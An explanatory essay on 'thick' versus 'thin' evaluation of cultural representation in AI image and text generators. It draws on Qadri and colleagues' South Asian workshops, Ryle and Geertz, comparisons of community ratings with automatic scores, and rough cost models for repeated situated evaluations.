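# Scale, generalisation and the evaluation of culture in machine learning

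## What do thick and thin evaluation mean, and what is the dispute about?

In thick evaluation, the people depicted in an artificial intelligence (AI) system's output judge it by what it means to them. They use their own categories and their knowledge of living in the culture, and usually discuss the output with one another. Thin evaluation means scoring observable features of an output against a fixed answer or scale, for example checking whether a generated picture of the Lotus Tower, Sri Lanka's tallest structure, has the tower's actual shape.

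The phrase "thick evaluations" comes from *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), a paper by four Google researchers about image generators, programs that draw a picture from a typed request. After workshops with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India, they argued that AI researchers increasingly use thin metrics to measure something thick. They also conceded that thick evaluation fits badly with two values in computing, generalisation and scale. Much of the dispute is about whether that counts against thick evaluation or against those values.

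### How researchers normally evaluate a model

A machine learning model is a program that learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out. To find out how well it has learned, researchers usually run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) list four parts of a benchmark: a learning problem, a standard split of the data into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks the models. Their simplest example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The model has to name the digit in each image, and each image has a label giving the right answer, which researchers call the ground truth.

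The score is an average. For a model $f$ and $n$ test items, each with an input $x_i$ and a ground-truth label $y_i$, the error is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the metric, a rule that turns the difference between the model's answer and the label into a number. In the simplest case a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0. The best current methods get about 99.87% of MNIST digits right, or thirteen mistakes in every 10,000, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved.

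By the 1980s DARPA, the American defence research agency, had spent years funding AI projects that promised a great deal, without a good way to tell whether any of them had made progress. Late in that decade it settled on shared problems, public training data and scoring on data the competitors had not seen. Researchers now use benchmarks built on that pattern to judge much of what counts as an advance in the field.

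The result of the formula depends on $y_i$, which somebody has to supply. For ImageNet, the collection of photographs behind much of the progress in computer vision, at least ten paid online workers labelled each image, and the curators threw out labels on which the workers disagreed. Each image kept one label, although about 20% of the images have several plausible ones, by an estimate that Freiesleben and Zezulka cite. The ImageNet competition allowed for this by accepting any answer that had the official label among its five guesses, but relying on a single official label still gave odd results, even for photographs of dogs. A model that offered "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" for a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer" got full marks. A model that offered two other breeds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign got none, though all of those could be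 reasonable for a dog sitting in a street.

An average also counts every mistake equally unless the metric weights them differently. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and Greer (2022) identify this as an unstated assumption of ordinary evaluation practice, along with the idea that researchers can judge a system apart from the context in which people use it.

Systems that write text or draw pictures are harder to test, because a request such as "a wedding in Lahore" has no one correct output. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (2026) lists three options: statistical tests on held-out data, benchmarks, and feedback from people. It describes the statistical tests as the cheapest and most scalable, and human feedback as costly. Researchers who want to measure culture have mostly used the cheaper methods. They compare generated images statistically with reference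 photographs, run automatic classifiers for skin tone and gender on the images, or ask anonymous online workers to score them on a short scale. *Back to the Communities* (2025) describes another common method, in which researchers list cultural proxies (objects or features that stand in for a culture) and have software check for them in a large set of images. A cultural benchmark is a test of any of these kinds that is meant to measure a model's knowledge of a culture or its fit with one.

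### Twitches, winks and sheep

The words "thick" and "thin" come from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who in lectures of the late 1960s tried to say what a person is doing when he sits and thinks. His example was *Le Penseur*, Rodin's statue of a seated man. Suppose the man is muttering geometrical words to himself. That is a true description of what he is doing, but the thinnest one. A thicker one is that he is trying out steps to see whether they lead to a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* explains that Ryle did not think the man was doing two things, muttering and something else. In the same way, a statesman who signs a peace treaty ends a war by writing the letters of his surname.

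The anthropologist Clifford Geertz made the distinction famous in *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973), where he retold Ryle's story of some boys who each rapidly contract the right eyelid. A camera would record the same movement every time. One boy has a twitch. Another is deliberately winking at a friend to pass on a particular message in a code they share, without the rest of the company noticing. A third is making fun of the winker's clumsy technique, and if he practised at home in front of a mirror, he would be rehearsing.

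A description can be very detailed and still be thin. A slow-motion film of the eyelid, with measurements of every muscle, is thin because it lacks the code, which exists only among the people who use it.

Geertz's own example was more complicated. In 1968 an informant told him about a Jewish trader named Cohen, whom raiders had robbed in the Moroccan highlands in 1912. The French had just arrived and had banned the local system of trade pacts. Under that system Cohen was owed several times the value of his goods, so he went with a friendly sheikh and some armed men, seized the raiders' flock, and after long talks came away with five hundred sheep. The French soldiers in the fort did not believe him, decided he was a spy for the rebels, took the sheep and put him in prison. The thin description, that a man came down the road with many sheep, fits everyone's account. Cohen and the Berbers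 on both sides saw the sheep as a lawful payment, while the French saw them as evidence of treason. Geertz concluded that what anthropologists call their data are "really our own constructions of other people's constructions".

He still thought interpretation should be open to criticism. He complained that interpretive work tends to escape systematic assessment, so that a reader either sees the point or does not, and he wrote that this was unacceptable in a field that claims to be a science. But he thought interpretive theory works differently from theory in physics. Its task, he wrote, is "not to generalize across cases but to generalize within them", much as a doctor uses a set of symptoms to diagnose one patient.

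### From description to evaluation

Applying the distinction to AI takes one more step, because an evaluator has to judge as well as describe. *Confusing the Map for the Territory*, a 2025 opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, gives a good example. A marketing professional asks an image generator for Pakistani city streets and gets one scene after another of dust, poverty and chaos. Any single picture might pass a check for accuracy, since Pakistan has dusty streets. The problem is the stereotype the pictures form together, which a checklist of objects would miss. The same article describes hate-speech detection software that flagged words such as "queer" after the people they once insulted had adopted them. Whether such a word is an insult depends on who uses it, to whom and why. The article concludes that for contested material a single ground-truth label "will always work against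 cultural diversity".

Qadri and colleagues accept thin evaluation for some questions. For example, they think a fixed answer is enough to judge whether a depiction of the Lotus Tower looks like the real one. They cite two anthropologists who defend thin description, John Jackson as a necessary starting point and Annelise Riles as useful for studying things spread over many places. They object when the method doesn't match the construct (the abstract thing a test is supposed to measure), and ask for thin methods for thin constructs and thick methods for thick ones. They suspect that physical correctness is a thin construct, but offer this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

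Others use "thick" in different senses. *Culture in the Code* (2026) reports Alondra Nelson's call for "thick alignment", in which developers study how human values arise in context before trying to fit AI systems to them. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, in *Taming Cultural Fractals*, want "thick outputs", meaning model answers that carry layers of cultural meaning. They consider general-purpose benchmarks inadequate for judging this and propose developing richer ones. The largest departure is *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025), which also starts from Geertz but proposes using language models to make thick description readable at scale. Researchers who accept Geertz's account can therefore still disagree about whether thick description has to be slow or done by people.

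### Two words with several meanings

A good deal of the argument turns on "generalisation" and "scale", and people use each of them for different things.

In the narrowest sense, a model generalises if it does about as well on new data as on the data it learned from. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) traces this concept to statistics, where it described how a model performs on inputs outside its training data. Strong mathematical results show that the average error on a test is a good estimate of the error on further items from the same source, provided that the test items are independent of the model, drawn at random from one unchanging source, and numerous enough.

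Researchers also say that a model generalises when it does well on other tasks, or on data from a different source. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that there is no general guarantee of this. When researchers built a new ImageNet test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, although their ranking stayed the same.

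For social scientists, by contrast, a finding generalises if it holds for other people and places. Many who do interpretive work aim instead for transferability, where the researcher gives a detailed account and readers judge whether it fits their own case. Qadri and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their findings generalise beyond the places they studied.

A test can generalise well in one of these senses and badly in another, so it matters which one a critic has in mind. A benchmark of 100,000 photographs of landmarks from every country could estimate a model's error on landmarks very precisely, and so generalise well in the statistician's sense, without showing whether Pakistanis would find the model's pictures of Pakistan insulting. Freiesleben and Zezulka express this gap as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that a measurement $M$ on a set of models $F$ supports a conclusion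 $I$ only together with some assumptions $A$. Inferring a broad ability from benchmark scores requires assuming that the test problem captures the ability, that the data represent its parts adequately, and that the metric reflects what success would be. Adding test items does not make any of these assumptions true. Critics of thin cultural benchmarks mostly dispute these assumptions, and their case can succeed even if the sampling is perfect.

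"Scale" is ambiguous in a similar way. It can mean more items, models or countries, or it can mean that a project grows without having to change its basic design, which the anthropologist Anna Tsing calls "scalability". Thick evaluation can scale in the first sense without scaling in the second. Someone with enough money could hold a thousand workshops, but if the people in each new place care about different things, the organisers have to redesign the questions every time. For example, many tests use skin tone as a measure of diversity, but it is not an important social marker in much of the world.

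### The argument, step by step

Qadri and colleagues make their argument about scale in a few sentences near the end of their paper. Taken apart, it goes like this.

1. Thick evaluation takes time and investment, because it needs deep engagement with a particular cultural context. This is an empirical claim. Records of hours, wages and recruitment could confirm it, and could also show whether the cost falls once somebody has done the work a few times.

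2. Thick evaluation admits several valid readings of the same output, since no single correct way to represent a social world exists. Part of this is empirical: do people who know a culture well disagree about an image, and do they still disagree after talking? The rest is conceptual. Counting disagreements cannot show that each reading is valid, because some of the people might simply be wrong.

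3. Thick evaluation therefore scales and generalises poorly. This is an inference, and it runs along two separate lines. Cost limits scale, and a cheaper method would weaken that line. The variety of valid readings limits generalisation, and no amount of money would change that, though a scoring method that kept several answers per item might get round some of it.

4. Computing rewards generalisation and scale, so thick evaluation is at odds with the field's incentives. This is a claim about motives and values. The authors cite earlier studies for it and do not test it themselves. The evidence would have to come from what researchers praise in their papers, what reviewers accept and what companies pay for.

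5. The difficulty also shows the limits of scale and generalisation, and not only the limits of thick evaluation. The authors say that their work demonstrates this empirically, but the step needs a conceptual premise as well.

The last step is reasonable if thick evaluation picks up something real and important that scalable tests miss. Otherwise it does not follow, since plenty of methods fail to scale because they are bad methods. The small size of the South Asian study matters less here than one might expect, because a few clear cases are enough to refute the idea that cultural representation is only a matter of accuracy. But a study of 37 people in three countries cannot show how often a thin score would mislead somebody choosing between two models, and it was not designed to.

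Defenders of benchmarks have their strongest case on the second question. ImageNet had one label per picture, a strange metric and scores that dropped on new data, but it still ranked models in roughly the same order as other image tests did. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that its rankings deserve more trust than its absolute scores. If thin cultural benchmarks ranked models in the same order as the communities concerned would, a developer could reasonably use them to choose a model, whatever they missed about meaning. ImageNet's record is only weak evidence that they would, because the tests that agreed with it also scored image classifiers against labels, and the comparison did not include the views of the people photographed.

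## What do people notice in images of their own culture that a benchmark does not measure?

Qadri and colleagues held South Asian workshops to study how people judge AI-generated images of their own cultures, and sorted what participants noticed into five dimensions. Ordinary image benchmarks measure only one of these well, which is whether a picture shows a particular object correctly.

### How the workshops ran

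Local partners, who were university researchers in Sri Lanka and Pakistan and a research manager in India, recruited participants by emailing local institutions and their own contacts. They also advised on which social differences mattered in each place. For instance, Hindus are a minority in Pakistan and Sri Lanka but not in India. The team selected 15 people per country, and 15 from India, 11 from Pakistan and 11 from Sri Lanka took part.

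Each participant wrote prompts that combined an identity with a place or event, such as a group of Punjabi women outside a particular mosque in Lahore. One of the researchers generated the images. The participants then looked at their own images alone and commented on whether each was a good representation of their cultural experience. The researchers deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined.

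Participants then attended workshops of about four hours, in person in Pakistan and Sri Lanka and online for the two Indian groups. They discussed what they wanted from the images, rewrote prompts over several turns to try to get better images, and talked about the results. The researchers transcribed the recordings and used thematic analysis, in which they tag passages with short codes, group the codes into themes and settle disagreements by discussion. The five dimensions are the researchers' summary of what people said, without a count of how often each one came up.

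### The five dimensions

Incorrectness is a mismatch between an image and a particular thing that exists outside it. The Sri Lankan participants, for example, could not get an image of the Lotus Tower with the right shape. There is only one Lotus Tower, so anyone with a photograph of it can check the image.

People notice missingness, the absence of things they expect to see. One Sri Lankan noticed that the images never showed post offices, railway stations or local food, and had no beaches, although "we are an island". Another missed the country's Naa and Bo trees.

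Specificity is whether a picture shows a particular group rather than a neighbouring one. An Indian woman looking at a picture of women in saris said that saris vary by region, that a Marathi one is a little different, and that these looked northern to her. A Pakistani participant thought the long dresses and hijabs in one image looked more Arab than Pakistani.

Coherence is whether the parts of a picture belong together and whether the people in it are doing something people would do there. One image showed people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, and a Punjabi participant said that nobody ever does this. Another showed women wearing jewellery at the Press Club in Pakistan. A participant said that women go there to protest, but these looked as if they had come for a picnic. What belongs in a picture can also change over time. The Punjabi participant remembered her mother and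 grandmother covering their heads, but said she no longer sees women do it, even in villages.

People notice an image's connotations, which are what it suggests beyond what it shows. A Pakistani man complained that "everyone has beards in these photos" and pointed to someone in the room who had none. Any one of the bearded men could be real, but the group thought that together they repeated a Western stereotype.

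People drew on more social knowledge for the later examples in this list. The researchers describe checking the Lotus Tower as almost a kind of pattern recognition. A viewer who objects to the boats has to know a rule that people rarely write down, and one who objects to the beards has to know what outsiders tend to think of Pakistan.

The step from one dimension to the next is not always so clear. A test could score specificity using a thousand photographs of saris that an expert has labelled by region, and it could count beaches. Deciding in advance how many beaches would be enough, or when repetition makes an accurate detail insulting, is harder. How often beards or beaches appear is also a property of a set of images, so a test that scores pictures one at a time cannot detect it. The same problem occurs in text. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) mentions models that kept suggesting the same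 snack, seblak, when asked about West Java.

Some researchers have scored the thicker dimensions anyway. In *CURE* (2025), language models scored between 0.54 and 0.79 on connotation (correctly identifying what a symbol stands for) and between 0.39 and 0.58 on specificity. The connotation score depends on each symbol having one accepted connotation, and the Pakistani workshop gives some reason to doubt that this is always the case.

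### Arguing about what a good picture is

One Pakistani participant asked the others whether they wanted AI to "wash away our sins" by leaving out the electricity poles, and concluded that always flattering the city would be inaccurate. Another said that officials and ambassadors would want the flattering version, while ordinary people wanted the stray cats and the poles. A third worried that insisting on realism would restrict the generator's artistic ability.

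The participants also disagreed about clothes. One woman thought images of Pakistani women should show the culture and not a small minority of women. A man replied that every picture showed the same culture, and that one in four could show a woman from a modern society. The woman had said earlier that she would not expect a crop top in a picture of a bazaar, "even though that is very me". She would presumably have given different answers to "does this look like you?" and "is this a good picture of Pakistan?", which a single rating scale would not separate.

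Qadri and colleagues distinguish gaps in knowledge from disagreements about what an image should represent. Participants' knowledge of the holiday Nauroz differed. One described ten days of celebration and egg-breaking contests in Skardu, in the north of Pakistan, and another described music and sports, while a woman from Punjab had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. They filled this gap by talking. Their disagreement about clothes was about what an image should represent, and not every discussion ended in agreement.

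Discussing the images also changed how participants judged them. A Sri Lankan participant said that five people would each point out different things in an image, and that after a discussion they would all have a keener eye for the next one. This helps people understand the images but makes measurement harder, because a group that repeats the exercise no longer judges in the same way.

Sometimes people were sure that an image was wrong but could not explain why. Two Indians and a Sri Lankan said something like "there's a vibe", and a Pakistani said "there's an energy". In *Back to the Communities*, which involved 59 people from 19 countries, a Swiss woman also found all the images "kind of off" and unsettling but could not say why. She wondered whether she was biased because she knew that a machine had made them. That is a fair worry, because some of this unease may be about AI images in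 general and have little to do with culture. The researchers had planned to turn a long list of cultural elements into a benchmark, but gave up after participants, especially those with expertise in cultural studies, warned them against a universal test.

A scoring guide cannot include a reaction that nobody can put into words. Patient questioning may help people describe part of it, and the workshops in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) tried this with blind and low-vision people and their sighted partners.

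### What earlier tests scored instead

Hall, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *DIG In*, compared generated images of everyday objects with real photographs from different parts of the world. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of numbers, which serves as a position in a space where similar pictures lie close together. The method draws a sphere around each real photograph, reaching as far as its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other real photographs. A generated picture counts as realistic if it lands inside any of the spheres. The realism score, called precision, is the share of generated pictures that do:

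$$P = \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D_g|} \mathbb{1}\big[h_g^{(i)} \in \text{manifold}(D_r)\big]$$

Here $D_g$ is the set of generated pictures, $D_r$ is the set of real photographs, $h_g^{(i)}$ is the position of the $i$-th generated picture, and the manifold is the region the spheres cover. The bracket equals 1 if the picture falls in that region and 0 otherwise. A second score, coverage, measures diversity as the share of spheres that contain at least one generated picture. A third, CLIPScore, measures how closely a picture matches its prompt.

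These scores showed that images of objects in Africa and West Asia were less realistic and less diverse than images of objects in Europe. A newer version of one generator also did worse on all three scores than an older version trained on less data, even though image generators had been improving on standard benchmarks. Thin tests can therefore detect cultural failures that other thin tests miss.

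A comparison with photographs depends on what the photographers chose to photograph. DollarStreet, one of the two reference collections, came from photographers who especially sought out "poor and remote environments". A generator that drew mostly poor households could therefore match it rather well, although participants in the South Asian workshops objected to that connotation of poverty.

Other tests counted demographic features. *DALL-Eval* (2022) used one model to judge whether the person in a picture looked male or female, and another program to estimate skin tone from the face, correct for the lighting and choose the nearest of ten shades. The researchers checked both detectors against human judgements. But skin tone matters less in some societies than in others, and even an accurate count of it does not capture connotation. An image of a Pakistani street with a perfect spread of skin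 tones could still show every man with a beard.

A test that asks people can still miss what they notice in an image if they can only give answers the researchers chose beforehand. *Where Culture Fades* (2025) had fifty participants pick the single culture each generated image most probably came from and rate from 1 to 5 how well it fitted a target culture. Stereotypes probably help an image do well on the first task, since beards and minarets make its culture easier to identify.

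### Other countries and other media

The workshop study covered one region and still images only. The organisers chose a purposive sample of 37 participants, selected for variety rather than to mirror the population. Thirty were under 35, and 31 had an undergraduate or postgraduate education. Asking for prompts that paired an identity with a landmark or event may also have steered participants towards iconic things. The researchers did not run a benchmark on the same images, so they could not show that thin scores would have differed from the participants' judgements. They also did not test whether those judgements could improve a model.

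In *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), an earlier study led by Qadri, South Asians complained that image generators showed vaguely "Eastern" scenery instead of their own cities, and drew India's majority culture better than regional celebrations such as Rajwadi Holi. The study covered the same region as the later one and shared some of its researchers, so it adds little independent support.

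The group sessions in *Back to the Communities* offer better support because people from eight countries, most of them outside South Asia, judged the images. The Ugandan evaluators called 60% of their images demeaning. Many showed only poor or rural scenes, even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. One woman thought such pictures would put tourists off. The Swiss evaluators found stereotypes in all their images but called none demeaning, because the pictures matched an idealised Switzerland that the country itself promotes, partly to tourists. A program that detected stereotypes would have given the Swiss images lower scores than the Ugandan ones. However, each group had only three or four people.

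*TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) examines stories written by language models rather than images. It derives seven categories of misrepresentation, starting from focus groups and individual surveys with 24 people in India. Several resemble the South Asian dimensions. "Unlikely scenarios", such as a city buzzing with excitement over one couple's wedding, is close to coherence. "Oversimplification" is close to specificity, as when one story used the pan-Indian word *rangoli* for a floor decoration that people in Kolkata call *alpana*. "Clichés", such as filter coffee in every South Indian household, covers much of connotation. There is no category for missingness.

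They then hired 108 annotators from 71 places in India to mark misrepresentations in 540 stories, and 88% of the stories contained at least one. That figure includes spelling and grammar mistakes, which dominated in languages other than English. In the English stories, the most common category was cultural inaccuracy, the kind of error closest to a factual mistake.

Bhagat and colleagues turned the errors in the models' stories into standalone questions, and the models answered 76.9% correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages. So the models often got things wrong in a story that they could get right when asked directly. Many cultural benchmarks are in effect quizzes, and a quiz on Indian culture would have made the models look much better than their stories did.

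*JuICE* (2026) applied the five dimensions to text from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Forty-four native speakers marked errors in 1,050 answers to everyday requests and explained each one in their own words. One story presented jasmine as a pleasant smell of the city, but to an Indonesian reader it suggests funerals and ceremonies. Another answer described black garlic in chocolate truffles and ice cream in modern Korean bakeries. An automatic check passed it because it agreed with a documented norm that Korean garlic bread is often sweet, but Korean annotators knew of no such desserts.

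The researchers also tested model judges, which are AI models that score another model's output. The six best found between 38% and 69% of the cultural inaccuracies, but only 19% to 31% of the cases where necessary cultural context was missing. We would expect this order if the dimensions do get harder to check from outside. But the researchers chose the five categories themselves, rather than getting them from the annotators in the four countries, and a model did most of the sorting. When two people sorted a sample of errors, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.59, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The study therefore shows that objections from other countries can be sorted into these categories, but not whether people there would have chosen the same ones.

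There is less evidence for video. In *CultureVidBench* (2026), raters screened by nationality, residence and language scored videos of their own culture, but against criteria written in advance. In *When Cultures Move* (2026), a model judge scored cultural relevance from the middle frame of each video. A single frame of the boys in Geertz's example would show a closed eyelid, but not the movement or what happened before and after it.

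### Do people and automatic scores disagree about the same images?

Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *CulturalFrames*, made the comparison that the workshop study lacks. They generated 3,637 images for prompts about greetings, religion, family and similar subjects in ten countries. Three local raters scored each image and said whether it failed on something stated in the prompt or something only implied, such as the sacred fire at a Hindu wedding.

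Raters gave less than full marks 44% of the time. In half of these cases they faulted only things the prompt stated, in 31% only things it implied, and in 18% both. This complicates the case for thick evaluation, because the most common problem was a failure to draw what the prompt explicitly asked for. But judging stated things can also require cultural knowledge. The words that raters most often marked as badly drawn included "Iranian", "Brazilian", "family" and "wedding", and a rater has to know Iran to judge that a scene does not look Iranian. Raters in Canada and Germany complained mostly about stated things, while those in Japan and Iran complained mostly about implied ones.

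What people notice may also change as generators improve. The most accurate of the four generators made about as many errors on implied things as on stated ones, while most of the others failed mainly on stated ones. *JuICE* found a similar pattern. Thick errors made up 70% of what people marked in American English but 36% in Bengali, where plain language mistakes were common. The researchers suggest that obvious mistakes may distract readers from subtler ones.

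The best automatic score had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the raters' judgements of how well images matched their prompts, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Nayak and colleagues call this poor, but the raters' correlation with one another was only 0.38, so the best score came fairly close to matching the raters as well as they matched each other. The gap was wider for the raters' overall scores, at 0.31 against 0.42. Each generator also made only one image per prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes stereotypes hard to spot. The complaint about beards made in the Pakistani workshop, for example, was about several images taken together.

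*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) repeats the comparison with three disability organisations. Blind people in Kenya wanted braille displays to look right, but they also wanted images of blind students in education and careers, because many people there think educating blind people is pointless. A leader in each organisation consulted the members, then rated images from 1 to 5 on how well they showed the community as it wished to appear. The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which is 0 when two orderings are unrelated) between the leader's ratings and several automatic scores, on 90 to 120 images per community.

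| Automatic score | Blind and low-vision people, Kenya | People of short stature, Kenya | Little people, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (match between image and prompt) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| CAIRE (cultural relevance) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LLaVAScore (a model rates the match) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| A model trained on that community's ratings | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Even CAIRE, a metric designed for culture, barely matched what the communities wanted. This is the most direct evidence so far that thin scores can differ from a community's own judgement of the same images. The evidence is weaker because the ratings come from one person per community, and because the trained models' lead over LLaVAScore was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

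The researchers also used the trained models as filters, to see whether the ratings could improve the images users see. An untrained version of the same model let through 95% to 100% of the images that the leaders had rated as bad. The trained versions let through 20% to 50% of them and kept 69% to 90% of the good ones. A filter does not change the generator. Changing it would require a reward signal, a score that a model learns to raise during training. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) describes cultural evaluations as good at finding failures but often difficult to convert into reward signals.

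## What does a situated evaluation cost, and why does the cost recur?

Qadri and colleagues say that thick evaluation takes time and investment, but the main text of their paper gives no wages, staff hours or budget. Other projects have published some of these figures, enough for a rough estimate of what a situated evaluation costs. An evaluation is situated if its result depends on the place, time and social position of the judges.

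### What the organisers pay for

The South Asian workshops needed local partners in three countries, recruitment and screening, facilitators, and four hours of each participant's time, plus the time they spent judging images beforehand. The researchers or their partners translated the recordings where necessary. All four researchers helped to prepare and analyse about 16 hours of discussion from four workshops.

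Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *STELA*, show the work involved in one item of a similar list. They wanted to draw rules for chatbot behaviour from discussions with women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians in the United States. Experts on hate speech against each group listed themes, and a language model generated hundreds of sample chatbot conversations for each theme. The researchers picked six to ten for each session, preferring ambiguous ones that people would disagree about.

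An outside company recruited 44 participants. Each spent about 30 minutes rating the appropriateness of the chatbot's answers on a seven-point scale, then joined one of eight 90-minute video discussions. A professional moderator who knew about language models led the discussions, and a researcher was always present. Two of the researchers separately turned their notes into rules, then compared the rules and merged those that overlapped, leaving 38. Four experts then checked the rules against what participants had said.

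Participants were paid $75 an hour, or $150 each, for a total of $6,600 over 88 hours. The article doesn't report the cost of the experts, the recruiting company, the moderator or the researchers' own time, and these probably cost more than the participants did.

### Fixed and recurring costs

A benchmark is usually expensive to build and cheap to run again. If $R$ is the number of model releases that somebody wants to test, its total cost is

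$$C_{\text{thin}} = F + mR$$

where $F$ is the fixed cost of writing the questions and collecting the answers, and $m$ is the cost of running the test on one more model. For a situated study that the organisers repeat in full each time, the total is

$$C_{\text{thick}} = cKR$$

where $K$ is the number of communities and $c$ is the cost of one study in one community. Another release adds $m$ to the first total and $cK$ to the second. The benchmark's cost per release is $F/R + m$, which falls towards $m$ as more models share the fixed cost. The situated study costs $cK$ per release however many releases there are.

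The organisers pay again for each community because someone who knows that nobody goes boating at a gurdwara may know nothing about street life in Kampala. They pay again for each model release because the participants judged the old model's pictures, and the new model generates different ones. If the culture changes, even the judgements of the old pictures may no longer hold.

The first formula understates the cost of cultural benchmarks, because $F$ also grows with the number of communities. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests everyday knowledge, such as what people eat at birthday celebrations, across 16 countries and regions and 13 languages. At least two people from each place wrote questions. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that made sense in only one country, and native speakers translated the remaining 500.

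Five people from each place then answered every question in a few words. If someone chose "I don't know", the researchers collected another answer. One or two people per country removed answers based on a misunderstanding of the question, merged variants such as "go to bed" and "sleep", and translated everything into English. In total, 658 people gave about 40,000 answers, five to each of 500 questions in 16 places. The researchers tested 16 models on the resulting dataset, and anyone can now test another without contacting any of those people.

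Myung and colleagues say that they paid more than the ethical standard set by Prolific, the online platform where they found most of their annotators. On the paper's checklist, they answered that it gives the hourly wage and the total spent on participants, but the appendix they point to contains neither. The BLEnD paper has 22 authors, including a native speaker for every place except North Korea, and gives no estimate of their hours. Some of that time went on deciding what to ask. Biega, Born and colleagues, in *Towards a Multidisciplinary Vision for Culturally Inclusive Generative AI*, report that Alice Oh, one of BLEnD's makers, described how difficult it is to define what a cultural benchmark should include.

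The cost of a cultural benchmark is therefore better written as $F_0 + fK + mR$, where $F_0$ is the cost of the shared questions and $f$ is the cost of collecting answers in one community. Both methods require paying people in every community, once for the benchmark and $R$ times for the situated study.

The cost per community also varies. Prolific supplied enough people for only eight of BLEnD's 16 places. For each of the others, including Ethiopia, Assam and northern Nigeria, the researchers recruited five people directly. They wanted annotators who had spent more than half their lives in the place, but three of the five for North Korea had not. A more exact version of the thick formula would replace $cK$ with the sum of each community's cost.

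Benchmarks also go out of date. One BLEnD question asks who the most famous track and field athlete in the US is, and the answers will change. Someone then has to pay $f$ again, but that might happen only every few years, while a model company may release several models in a single year.

### A worked example

The South Asian workshops took about 37 × 4 = 148 hours of participants' time. Suppose that an organisation wanted something similar on a world scale, with 12 people meeting for four hours in each of 50 communities, for a company that releases three models a year. One study takes $c = 12 \times 4 = 48$ participant-hours, so a year takes

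$$cKR = 48 \times 50 \times 3 = 7{,}200 \text{ participant-hours}$$

At STELA's rate of $75 an hour, that comes to $540,000, not including staff time. If each of the 150 workshops took 100 hours of recruiting, translating, facilitating and analysing, the staff would work 15,000 hours, which is about eight people working full time for a year. These numbers are all illustrative, and the 100 hours is a guess because none of the studies above reports the real figure.

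The total depends heavily on two assumptions: that the organisers repeat the study for every release, and that nothing they learned last time is of any use. To relax them, let $\rho$ be the share of the work that they have to repeat for each later release. The cost of $R$ releases is then

$$C = cK\,[1 + \rho(R-1)]$$

If $\rho = 1$, this reduces to the thick formula. If $\rho = 0$, the cost is $cK$ however many releases there are, so it is fixed, like the cost of a benchmark. The table applies this to the example.

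| What the organisers do in 50 communities | Participant-hours in a year | Participants' pay at $75 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Full workshop for each of three releases ($\rho = 1$) | 7,200 | $540,000 |
| Full workshop for the first release, then a one-hour session for each of the other two ($\rho = 1/4$) | 3,600 | $270,000 |
| One full workshop a year | 2,400 | $180,000 |
| One full workshop every three years | 800 on average | $60,000 |

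None of these studies returned to the same community with a newer model, so they do not measure $\rho$. There are reasons to think it is below 1. What people want from a model probably changes more slowly than the models do. STELA's rules, for example, describe how a chatbot should behave without mentioning any particular chatbot. Organisers who have heard a Pakistani complaint that every man in the pictures has a beard also know what to look for next time, although somebody still has to check the new model.

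It is less clear how much carries over from one community to another. Some STELA rules came up in all four groups, such as backing up factual statements with sources and avoiding stereotypes. Others came from one group, such as the Latino participants' rule against calling undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens". An organiser who skipped that group to save money would have missed that rule. All four groups lived in the United States and spoke fluent English, so communities further apart might share fewer rules. Bergman and colleagues describe their method as scalable by design, but they leave open how many groups it would have to cover, and the formula doesn't limit $K$ either.

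### The price of human ratings

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) gives some piece rates for Samiksha, a test of health chatbots in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam built between June and August 2025. Representatives of five Indian health organisations told the team what people ask about and what a good answer looks like. Fifteen paid workers then wrote 810 questions, such as whether eating papaya leaves helps against dengue fever. A group of 23 workers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated answers from three models and compared them in pairs.

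The workers earned 10 rupees for each question and 20 rupees for each evaluation. Hamna and colleagues do not report a total, but it can be estimated. The 15 workers also translated and adapted 780 questions from real chatbot logs, so writing and adapting questions cost about 15,900 rupees. Three models answered 810 questions, giving 2,430 answers to rate and 2,430 pairs to compare. If one worker did each rating and each comparison, the evaluations cost 97,200 rupees. The estimated total is about $1,300 at 2025 exchange rates, for three languages and three models.

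Rating a fourth model's 810 answers in the same way would cost about $190, and rating a hundred models about $19,000. Hamna and colleagues nevertheless say that evaluating tens of thousands of items purely by hand would be "prohibitive in terms of time and cost". The problem with time is clearer than the problem with cost, because a hundred models would mean 81,000 answers, or about 3,500 for each of the 23 workers, who also had to record a spoken explanation of every rating.

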